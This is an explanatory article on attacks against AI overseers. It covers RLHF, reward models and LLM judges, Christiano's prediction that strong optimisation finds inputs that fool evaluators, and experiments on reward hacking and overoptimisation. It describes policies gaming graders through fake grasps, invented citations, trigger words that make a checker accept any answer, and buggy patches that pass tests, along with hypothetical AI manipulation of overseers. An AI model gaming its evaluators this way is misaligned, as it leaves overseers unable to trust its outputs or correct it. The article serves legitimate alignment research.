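# Attacks on AI overseers, from the predicted danger to the observed cases

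## Who judges AI outputs, and how the judgments are used

An AI overseer is a person, group of people or program that judges an AI model's outputs. Developers use these judgments to train models, rank them and decide which outputs to trust. An overseer attack is an input that makes the overseer approve or do something it should not, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that a system strongly optimized to win a person's approval would find inputs on which that person's judgment fails. Researchers have since found many inputs that fool AI judges, but the evidence about human judges is more disputed.

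### Why models learn from judgments

A language model is first trained to predict text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with only this initial training, continues an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to senators, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

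Further training needs a signal that marks one output as better than another. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from, and argue that code can't provide it for most useful tasks. A few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go, but a person has to judge whether a car drives well. For some tasks, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, no single person can take in enough information to judge, and the real results may take years to appear.

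Judging responses is also easier for people than writing rules. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One reply briskly tells the user to practise and stop overthinking it, and another sympathises before giving much the same advice. Most people could say which reply they would rather receive, but few could write down the rule behind their choice. Unlike sample answers, which only give a model something to copy, these choices also show it which responses to avoid.

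The weakness of the approach is that a judgment is a proxy for what developers want. Christiano and colleagues (2018) give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and probably correlates with long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard to maximise satisfaction may instead keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### Four kinds of overseer

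Human raters are the oldest and most obvious overseers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the games' scores. The training relied on non-experts, who compared pairs of short clips of behaviour and chose the better of each pair. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post on the same work, reports that this method sometimes worked better than training on the environment's built-in reward, because people shaped the reward better than the programmer had.

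The same post describes an early case of a fooled rater. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. This is a false positive, meaning that the overseer accepts a wrong or worthless output. The robot need not have had any notion of deceit, because the evaluators rewarded what looked like a grasp and training produced that behavior. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

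People are slow and expensive, so developers rarely ask them to judge every output. In the 2017 experiments they judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A reward model fills the gap. It is a model trained on human (or AI) preferences to give outputs a score, and training then maximises that score. The usual way to fit one, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B to the difference between their scores:

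P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of output A. If two outputs have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The score therefore predicts what raters would favour, and it measures truth or usefulness only to the extent that their choices did. A reward model will also score any output, including those quite unlike any that raters saw.

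An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models, often on written instructions alone. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of outputs being judged, C is the context (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples) and R is the verdict. The judge gives a single output an absolute assessment, compares two outputs, and ranks three or more. In a common variant, C includes a reference answer, so the judge only has to decide whether the output agrees with it.

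These arrangements fail in different ways. For example, the order of two outputs may influence a judge that compares them, an error that can't occur when it scores a single output. But in every arrangement, the judge receives its instructions and the output together as text, so the model being judged writes part of what the judge reads. Lambert classes LLM judges as a form of reward model, and when their scores are used in training, they do the same job.

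A mechanical checker applies a fixed rule. For example, a test suite runs a program that a model wrote, or a script compares the last line of a solution with the known answer. Training on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as the newest type of post-training (the training that follows text prediction). Flattery has no effect on a test suite, but the suite covers only what its author thought to test, so a program that returns the expected values for those cases and nonsense for all others will pass. Many correct answers are also worded in ways that no script can match. Developers then often use an LLM judge for the comparison, which brings back some of the weaknesses the checker was meant to remove.

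### One answer on its way through RLHF

Lambert divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences from human raters and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being trained is called the policy.

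Suppose that in the last step the prompt asks how to sleep better (the question is Lambert's, the rest is invented for illustration). The policy produces two answers. One recommends, in a single sentence, a regular bedtime and no late caffeine. The other gives similar advice under neat headings and adds a study that does not exist. The reward model scores the plain answer at 1 and the answer with the invented study at 3, which amounts to a forecast that about 88% of raters would prefer the second. An update follows. In its simplest form, the change that each output makes to the policy's parameters is proportional to

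(score − average score) × ∇ log π(output | prompt)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the output, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise that probability. The average score is 2. The plain answer therefore gets a weight of −1 and becomes less likely, while the answer with the invented study gets +1 and becomes more likely.

The false positive could have come from the raters or from the reward model. The raters may have had no time to look up references and tended to choose whichever answer seemed better researched, in which case the reward model learned their habit correctly. Or the raters may have chosen well every time, and the reward model wrongly learned from their choices to score references highly. The update is the same in both cases, and because it applies to the whole response, it reinforces the invented study along with the sound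 advice around it. In the next round the policy produces more answers with invented studies, these score well again, and an occasional error becomes a habit. The developers don't have to intend this, and neither does the policy, if it can intend anything at all.

Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and lists a bias towards length among the known problems. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy score, which training maximises, from a gold score, a more trusted measure that they use to check whether quality improved. They call it reward hacking when the policy raises the proxy score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Developers usually penalise the policy for drifting too far from its starting point. How much damage a given error does depends on selection pressure, which is how hard the search or training process pushes towards outputs that the overseer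 scores highly.

How a judgment is used matters as much as its accuracy. An LLM judge that wrongly passes one answer in a hundred may still be good enough for comparing two models. The same judge is riskier as the source of a training signal, because training will make the kind of answer it wrongly passes more common.

### Building a stronger overseer out of a weaker one

Iterated amplification, proposed in the 2018 paper, is one way to help people judge outputs that are too hard to judge unaided. A person splits a question into parts, several copies of the model in training answer the parts, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to predict the whole team's answers, and the improved model supplies the assistants for the next round. At the start the copies are useless and the person answers only easy questions, but the team should always remain somewhat more capable than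 the model that learns from it.

For example, a person choosing between two designs for a public transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what risks each carries. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Estimating the construction cost means finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh cheap construction against reliable service, and the authors hope the model will learn such value judgments along with the skill.

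*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the ideal end point as a massive tree of humans who consult each other. In the much more modest experiments of 2018, the model learned five algorithmic tasks, including finding distances in a graph, almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions, so the results give no evidence on whether people can split real questions well. Adding people to the tree also doesn't automatically make it safer, since they may all fall for the same bad argument.

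### Proposing a scheme and trying to break it

Much of this work was theoretical and resembled how cryptographers test ciphers. One person proposes a scheme for training a safe AI, and another looks for a case in which it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls them the builder and the breaker. Its running example is an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond, and people judge the system's plans by what the camera would show.

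The builder first proposes attaching a "reporter" to the model, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker then describes a different reporter, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree on every training case, so nothing in the training data favours the honest one. They give different answers only when someone has tampered with the camera in a way that no person could detect.

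The breaker needs only one plausible story of how this outcome could happen, and does not have to show that it is likely. The builder must then either find a flaw in the story or propose a new scheme. The authors use this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on AI of human ability may fail soon afterwards, with too little time left to invent another. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds the practical reason that it is often quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

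That essay applies the method to human feedback. An AI that understands the world better than its evaluators finds a plan to gain influence by means they cannot see, then uses that influence to fake what the cameras show. The faked footage looks better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the evaluators choose it. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. The essay then considers amplification as a fix and tells a story in which it fails too.

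One objection is that real neural networks are nothing like the tidy reasoners in these stories. Christiano answers that a scheme that fails for simple reasoners is unlikely to work for messier ones. This seems a fair defence of using the method to filter out bad schemes, but the method doesn't help estimate how often a failure will occur. Christiano also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

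The idea of an attack on the overseer seems to have developed through an earlier exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai. In the online discussion *Control and security*, Christiano suggested protecting AI systems with red teams, which search for inputs that cause disaster so that training can remove the weakness. Wei Dai objected that a human judge would have to teach the red teams what a disaster looks like, and would inevitably miss some disasters that a capable enough AI would eventually trigger. Christiano responded by looking for ways to make bad inputs harder to find. This became security amplification, which means combining overseers so that the group is harder to attack than any member. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively.

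Christiano predicted a failure involving a human overseer, a policy under heavy selection pressure, and an input on which the overseer's judgment fails. Many of the recorded cases instead involve one language model judging another, and researchers found some of the inputs by deliberately searching for them. Where the overseer was a person, the cause may have been just a plausible wrong answer and too little time to check it. These differences raise the question of whether the failures now seen in AI judges and human raters are the one Christiano predicted or only resemble it.

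## The attack predicted for human overseers

Christiano made the prediction in October 2016, in a proposal for making AI systems harder to exploit. The proposal starts from the claim that any particular way of getting judgments out of a person will go surprisingly wrong on many inputs. The causes Christiano lists include trickery, threats, bugs in the software that collects the judgment, and stranger possibilities like the one in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, where seeing a certain image wrecks a programmer's mind. Christiano thought that if developers aggressively optimise something to win a person's approval, they will probably "zoom in on the unreasonable part of the space".

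### Why a hard search ends at the overseer's mistakes

A search for outputs that an overseer will approve ranks them by how much approval they get, regardless of how they get it. Among ordinary answers, approval roughly follows quality, which limits how high they can score, but an answer that breaks the overseer's judgment can score higher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can write a million different plans. The overseer gives honest plans between 0 and 9 points according to their merit. Because of some flaw, the overseer would also give ten worthless plans 10 points each. A plan picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the ten. If the system writes 1,000 plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping one of the ten is about 1%. With 100,000 plans it is about 63%, and if the system searches all million, it is certain to keep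 one. The chance rises with the selection pressure, even though the overseer is equally fallible in every case.

The argument works only if some of the overseer's flaws raise approval above what the best honest answer can get. Flaws that make the overseer too harsh don't cause this problem, because the search passes over the answers they penalize. Christiano had no measurements showing that people have flaws that inflate approval, and relied on an analogy with computer security, where complicated systems typically turn out to have many vulnerabilities, both human and technical. Christiano also called people relatively secure, meaning that other people can't reliably exploit them. The prediction is therefore about searches stronger than a human swindler, so the fact that most people cope with swindlers most of the time isn't evidence against it.

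*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a later restatement from the research organisation FAR AI, concerns "helpers", meaning models that developers use to train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal, or when it knows enough about its own situation to have a reason to do so. It is less likely to exploit a helper whose output has little to do with its training, such as a tool that only inspects a model for unwanted goals. The likelihood also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computation it has for developing an exploit.

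### What a model inherits from the people it learned from

Replacing the person with a model doesn't remove the problem. A model that imitates someone well will respond as that person would, so an input that makes the person behave badly should make the model behave badly too. Christiano extended this argument to models trained to win a person's approval.

This holds only for a competent imitator. A poor one might resist the input that fools the person but fail on another that the person would handle easily. Christiano intended security amplification to remove only the weaknesses copied from people, not those that come from a model's own training. In the recorded cases, a failure in a reward model or an LLM judge is evidence about human judgment only if the model got the weakness from people.

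### Errors that more judges can outvote, and errors they can't

To separate attacks from ordinary mistakes, Christiano imagined a group of many copies of himself. Perhaps one day in a million, a copy feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Two copies are very unlikely to have the urge at the same moment, so the rest of the group can overrule the one that does. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group's work, it will persuade every other copy that hears it, so adding more copies doesn't help. Christiano called the first problem one of reliability and the second an attack.

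Random and systematic errors can look identical in a test. If a judge gets 1% of answers wrong through independent lapses of attention, a majority vote of three such judges is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But if a fixed 1% of answers fool the judge every time, adding copies of that judge doesn't reduce the error rate. Both judges score 99% on a random sample, but only the second has errors that an optimiser can find and exploit repeatedly. Real raters differ from each other, so a mixed panel gives some protection, but only where its members have different weaknesses.

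Under Christiano's strict definition, an agent has been attacked only if it stops behaving cooperatively, where cooperative behaviour means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. A rater who overlooks an invented reference is still trying to help, so hasn't clearly been attacked. The 2016 proposal used a looser standard, under which a judge behaves badly if it fails to do even roughly what its developers want. Neither version requires a malicious author, and a training process can produce an attack.

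### Measuring security by the difficulty of the search

Christiano preferred to measure an overseer's security by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour, rather than by the share of random inputs that do. A bad input can be very rare and still easy to find. A lock with a twelve-letter code has about 10^17 possible codes, of which one opens it. Without any feedback, nobody will guess it, but if the lock clicks whenever a letter is right, 312 tries are enough. The right code is equally rare in both locks, but only the silent one is secure. An overseer who gives scores is more like the clicking lock, because each score shows whether the last change helped. If finding a bad input is exponentially difficult, however, nobody will run into one in practice, even though it exists.

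Christiano later turned this into a number. Imagine drawing questions at random by a mixture of all the methods a person might use without evil intent: typing random characters, thinking of events in their own life, flipping coins to work down through a hierarchy of topics. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in 10^8 draws has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that comes up once in 10^30 draws has a complexity of about 100 bits. A person's security is the complexity of the simplest attack on them. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected to find a better one.

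Christiano's accompanying estimates concern a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has been briefed on every problem anyone could think of. He felt pretty safe relying on there being no attack on such a person among 10^8 sampled questions, but pretty unsafe with a number like 10^30. He didn't know where attacks would start to appear between those numbers. These figures are intuitions, but people could test the lower one.

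Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need about fifty years to write 10^8. But Christiano suspected that with a little deliberate selection the writers would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, a range that includes 10^8. A writer could also devise a method that generates many questions at once, and only those that looked like possible attacks would need to be tested on a person. Christiano would have been surprised if such a search turned up an attack on a careful overseer, and thought that if it did, the overseer could probably be strengthened. The same approach is hopeless for 10^30 questions, which would take 5 × 10^20 years even at 2 billion a year.

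A search that found nothing would offer limited reassurance, because the sampling leaves out actively evil strategies, and a system under pressure to win approval has no reason to avoid the questions that only such a strategy would produce. The sample would also almost never include a long argument that only a superior intelligence could compose, which is one of the attacks Christiano most wanted to guard against.

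### A magic phrase, a compelling argument and a broken intuition

Christiano worked through three hypothetical vulnerabilities to see whether splitting a question among many judges could protect against them.

In the magic phrase scenario, an agent fails badly whenever it sees certain words, such as "not playing solitaire" in Christiano's example. The failure has nothing to do with what the words mean, and the agent can't try to avoid the phrase because it doesn't know the phrase is dangerous. In a harsher version, the agent fails if it even thinks of the phrase. Someone reveals the letters one at a time, and nothing happens until the agent has read "not playing so". It then imagines how the sentence might end, thinks of "solitaire" and fails without warning. A defence has to work without anyone discovering the phrase, since an adversary smarter than the defenders may discover it first. Christiano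 thought the agent probably couldn't be helped if the phrase were as common as "one more", because it would fail constantly even without an attacker.

An unreasonably compelling argument works through its meaning. A judge whose beliefs usually become more accurate after hearing human arguments may still be helpless against arguments from a more powerful intelligence, some of which might persuade without giving any good reason to believe the conclusion. In the extreme case, such arguments could convince people of practically anything. Changing how the judge handles individual words does not protect against them, because the judge eventually has to evaluate the argument itself. Wei Dai had already raised the possibility in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, which imagines an AI outside an impregnable fortress persuading the owner to replace their goals with its own, using an extremely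 convincing but wrong philosophical argument. Dai asked whether the owner's property rights were still secure, and how anyone could define the point at which a mind has been subverted.

Christiano offered a test for when persuasion is unreasonable. If you learned that you would hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe its conclusion, you could accept the conclusion now. Your evaluation has gone wrong if you would no longer think you should have been persuaded once you fully understood how the argument persuaded you. The error may be in a single step that looked sound but wasn't, or in how the steps fit together.

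The difficult case for this test is an argument that still convinces the judge after they review how it convinced them, then review that review, and so on. If such an argument exists and is false, amplification cannot make fooling the overseer harder than finding that argument. Christiano thought this conceivable but struggled to construct an example, and wasn't sure that an argument which survives so much scrutiny should count as an attack. It is hard to see how the reviewers could settle this themselves, since they may have been fooled.

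The broken intuition is a failure in a single step of thought. Some questions take twenty seconds to ask, and a person answers them at once but can't explain where the answer came from. Most of these answers may be right and a few extremely unreliable. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and give an irrational answer. An adversary could then make an important decision depend on one of the unreliable answers. Here at least a judge can take precautions without analysing the intuition itself: they can ask the question again with the details varied, compare reactions to similar cases, look for reasons why this reaction might mislead, and treat it as one piece of evidence among others. Christiano again doubted that there were clear grounds for calling a reaction a vulnerability if it passed all these checks.

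### Wei Dai's claim that the safe region is small

In December 2018, Dai argued that the problem was worse than some hidden bugs in a mostly sensible person. In two posts, now listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page, and in the discussion that followed, Dai suggested that people probably behave sensibly only in a small and hard-to-define region of possible inputs, "with a lot of bad behavior all around that region".

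Machine learning models often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to cause an error. They also fail under distributional shift, when a situation differs from those they were trained on. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. Even an AI that isn't hostile might trigger them by giving people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up, or by offering them pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist. An AI sincerely trying to find out what people most want could in effect be searching for inputs on which their values fail.

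Dai expected that an AI setting out to manipulate people would have the advantage. An attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the intended values, which makes manipulation a straightforward optimisation problem. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but people would also lose the conversations through which their values improve.

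Dai's example of an input outside the safe region is a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. He asks whether the player may switch it off, and whether it matters if they first save the game but never mean to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Leaving the game on forever isn't a safe default either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. A commenter had proposed that gut instincts are the safety check on runaway theories, since a grand plan to kill a class of people feels wrong. Dai answered that those instincts were trained on a very narrow range of situations and can't be trusted beyond it.

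Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. Shah fully expected people's quick value judgments to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar environments. But people can also reason explicitly and have some sense of what they don't know, which should often let them notice that something is off. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree, but argued that the check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or when one is confident enough to override the other. Explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answer among friendly people, and still be wrong very often along the way. Dai suspected that the check is usually good enough against other people, with Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible exceptions,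 but doubted that it would hold up against stronger optimisation.

Shah agreed on balance, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. I think this is the best evidence in the exchange against the safe region being small.

It doesn't show how well the same reasoning works when something is searching for its mistakes, and it is little help to a rater who has only a minute for each answer. Dai also asked whether very different machine learning systems could check each other. Shah answered that adversarial examples tend to carry over from one neural network design to another, so combining several designs mostly doesn't help.

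Christiano objected that the analogy adds little, because hardly anyone disputes that people behave badly on some inputs, and both the details of the problem and the available solutions look quite different from those in machine learning security. Dai replied that the analogy had changed the estimate of how many such inputs there are, from rare edge cases to most possible inputs, and that this calls for much more distrust of human overseers. Christiano accepted that people might have critical failures of judgment outside the situations they can comprehend. In Christiano's view, the two still disagreed mildly about how important and tractable this problem is compared with others.

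Another commenter asked what it could mean for values to have adversarial examples. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong about the animal, but a person's values seem to be the standard by which one would judge those values mistaken. Dai had no definitive answer but appealed to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others: a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain has less authority than one with a deep philosophical justification. The prediction is therefore easiest to check in fields such as mathematics or programming, where an answer is right or wrong whatever the overseer thinks of it.

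### What the prediction commits one to

Someone who accepts Christiano's prediction should expect the following of a real case:

1. The weakness lies in human judgment. The overseer is a person, or a model that picked up the weakness from people. A flaw that comes only from a model's own training is a different problem, however similar it looks.
2. The failure repeats. The same input fools the overseer again and fools copies of the overseer too, so a bigger panel of similar judges is little help.
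3. Ordinary sampling seldom turns up such inputs, while optimisation does. If an overseer is often wrong about everyday answers, no search is needed to explain it. Dai's version differs here, since it implies that failures become common as soon as the situation is strange enough.
4. With the same overseer, more selection pressure brings more failures, and approval goes on rising after quality has stopped. It would count against the prediction if careful people, after a thorough check, still endorsed the results of very heavy optimisation.
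5. The overseer would withdraw the approval on fully understanding how it came about. Otherwise the case may be an honest change of mind.
6. Nobody has to intend the attack. Proof that a model had planned to deceive its overseer would go beyond what Christiano predicted, and a lack of such proof doesn't refute it.
7. By the 2016 standard, it is enough that the overseer fails to do even roughly what the developers want. By the later definition the overseer must stop cooperating, for instance by sabotaging the work, and a case can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

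## How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

An overseer's error does most harm once something finds it and keeps producing the inputs that trigger it. An outside person can do this by trying inputs until one works. Training can do it without anyone intending to, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. A policy might also do it deliberately, if it had some idea of what its grader rewards and chose its outputs to match. All three may arrive at the same input, but a defence that looks for bad intentions cannot help when training produces that input unintentionally.

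### People, training and the policy itself

Outside searchers have found flaws even in very capable systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. KataGo doesn't grade anything, but the result counts against the hope that a capable enough overseer will have no exploitable flaws.

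*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes a case closer to grading. An attacker tried to write software fixes that were known to be wrong but would still pass the tests meant to check them. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt per task, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts.

Wei Dai was more worried about the training process. In an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, Dai pointed out that a policy may trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation without planning an attack. Its reasoning about some unrelated topic may happen to trigger the flaw, and training then reinforces that reasoning because it scores well. An overseer that is smarter than the policy and sees some of its reasoning might notice a planned attack, but those advantages may not protect it when there is no plan to notice.

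In a more everyday example from Dai, someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries various ways to protect the network. One of them happens to make the detector report no problem during an attack, so the person uses it much more. Christiano had argued that overseers who make their own decisions are safer because they understand why those decisions work. But he thought an overseer running a really powerful search would be scary for the same reason.

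Hubinger agreed that the concern was real and proposed saving successive versions of the model during training. The overseer would inspect them for signs of a developing attack, and developers would retrain from just before it appeared. Hubinger also expected the training process to be "quite a lot dumber than the model", and so thought the most worrying attacks would come from the model rather than from the training process. Dai answered that a dumb process with far more computation could search harder than the model and eventually find every attack. Hubinger conceded that "dumb" may have been the wrong word, and said the important point was that training is slow and continuous, so some earlier version of the model, once amplified, can always oversee the current one. Dai wasn't sure that this would stay true, since people can sometimes optimise in leaps and future algorithms might do the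 same.

Gradual change helps only if the overseer can recognise the early stages of a flaw it doesn't know it has. Hubinger admitted that how to look for attacks was the hard part and still a very open question. He and Dai also had different schemes in mind. Hubinger meant a model that learns to imitate the overseer's answers, with a separate check on whether its reasoning is transparent. Dai meant reinforcement learning on the overseer's evaluations, where training can exploit any flaw in them. RLHF uses this second arrangement, which Hubinger mostly agreed is harder.

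### How many accepted answers are right

Suppose an LLM judge passes 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. How far anyone should trust an accepted answer still depends on the policy that wrote it. If a is the fraction of the policy's answers that are right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.95a / (0.95a + 0.02(1 − a))

On fairly hard problems, the policy might be right 5% of the time. Of 100,000 answers, 5,000 are right, and the judge passes 4,750 of them. It also passes 1,900 of the 95,000 wrong ones, so about 71% of accepted answers are right. On much harder problems, the policy might be right only 0.1% of the time. The judge passes 95 right answers and 1,998 wrong ones, so only about 4.5% of accepted answers are right. In both cases the judge passes 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, but the harder problems produce far more wrong answers for every right one.

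Developers can't solve this by having the policy write answers until the judge accepts one. In the easier case, that takes about 15 answers on average, and the accepted answer is right only 71% of the time. In the harder case, it takes about 48, and the accepted answer is right only 4.5% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives cap the accuracy of this method however much computation it uses. When they included a penalty for accepting a wrong answer in their experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

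The 2% false-positive rate may also rise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once they came from stronger models. A rate measured before training may therefore be far too low by the end of training.

### When the same wrong answer always passes

Training can make a judge's errors much more harmful, depending on which wrong answers the judge accepts. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes many answers in each round, the judge discards those it rejects, and the policy learns to reproduce the rest in the same proportions.

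The judge could pass 2% of wrong answers in two ways. With random errors, every wrong answer has an independent 2% chance of passing each time it is judged. With a fixed error, one kind of wrong answer always passes and all others fail, and this kind makes up 2% of the policy's wrong answers at the start. The table shows the percentage of the policy's answers that are right after each round.

| Judge's false positives | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 50 rounds |
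|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 71% | 99% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| Fixed | 5% | 71% | 70% | 69% | 17% |
| Random | 0.1% | 4.5% | 69% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Fixed | 0.1% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

A wrong answer that passes by luck has only a 2% chance of passing again, so random errors soon disappear. Even a policy that starts out right once in a thousand tries is almost always right after three rounds. The fixed error remains after every round and slowly becomes more common, because the judge still rejects one right answer in twenty. If the judge accepted every right answer, the mixture would not change after the first round. In real training, the wrong answer may also have the advantage of being easier to produce.

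In the bottom row, the judge accepts about 2% of answers at the start and 99.8% after one round, when fewer than 5% are right. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would think that training had gone very well.

Youden's index J, a common summary of a judge's accuracy, is the share of right answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. Here J = 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. A formula in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives an average reward of 0.95 − 0.93p from this judge for a policy whose answers are wrong a fraction p of the time. If the judge's errors are random, making fewer mistakes therefore always raises the policy's average reward. The judge with the fixed error starts with the same J but leads to the opposite result.

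Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers support this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the outcome of training well. In Gupta and Joshi's controlled arithmetic tasks, a policy trained with an accurate checker got 85.6% of answers right on the first try. When the checker also accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word, the policy ended at 0.6%. With a different trigger it levelled off at 64.3%, and it never exploited one that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the chance of acceptance and how often the policy produced it before training.

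Random errors do much less harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the whole group of verdicts on a problem's answers. Reversing 20% of these groups left the average score within one percentage point of the score without noise, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points. The model can still learn because correct verdicts outnumber reversed ones, so training still favours correct answers on average. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. Reversing verdicts on individual answers did more damage than reversing whole groups at the same rate. These experiments drew the errors afresh each time, so they provide little evidence about a judge that consistently makes the same mistake.

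Training does not always amplify a permanent error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that were too lenient as written, with no planted flaws. Training did not amplify the false positives in any of the three model families, and in one family they declined. However, in one run that looked harmless overall, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. A likely reason for the mild result is that a bug that passes one task's tests usually does not help on the next, whereas a word that makes the checker accept any answer works on every task.

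Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. The evidence is strong but narrow. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### The laws of overoptimisation

Reward models give scores rather than verdicts, so their errors are harder to count. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how quality changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models,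 with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, while the policy itself stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes to produce higher-scoring answers. The gold score followed a different curve in each case:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

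reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. It is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. A KL divergence of 4 means that these answers have typically become about 55 times as likely. For best-of-n, the authors calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives as an upper bound.

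The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as d grows. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so the two curves have different values of α and β.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

d = α / 2β, where R = α² / 4β

Further selection lowers quality, and at d = α/β the chosen answers are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 150. The gain disappears at d = 4, which would require choosing the best of about 24 million answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually.

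Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n law after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also warned against using KL divergence to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

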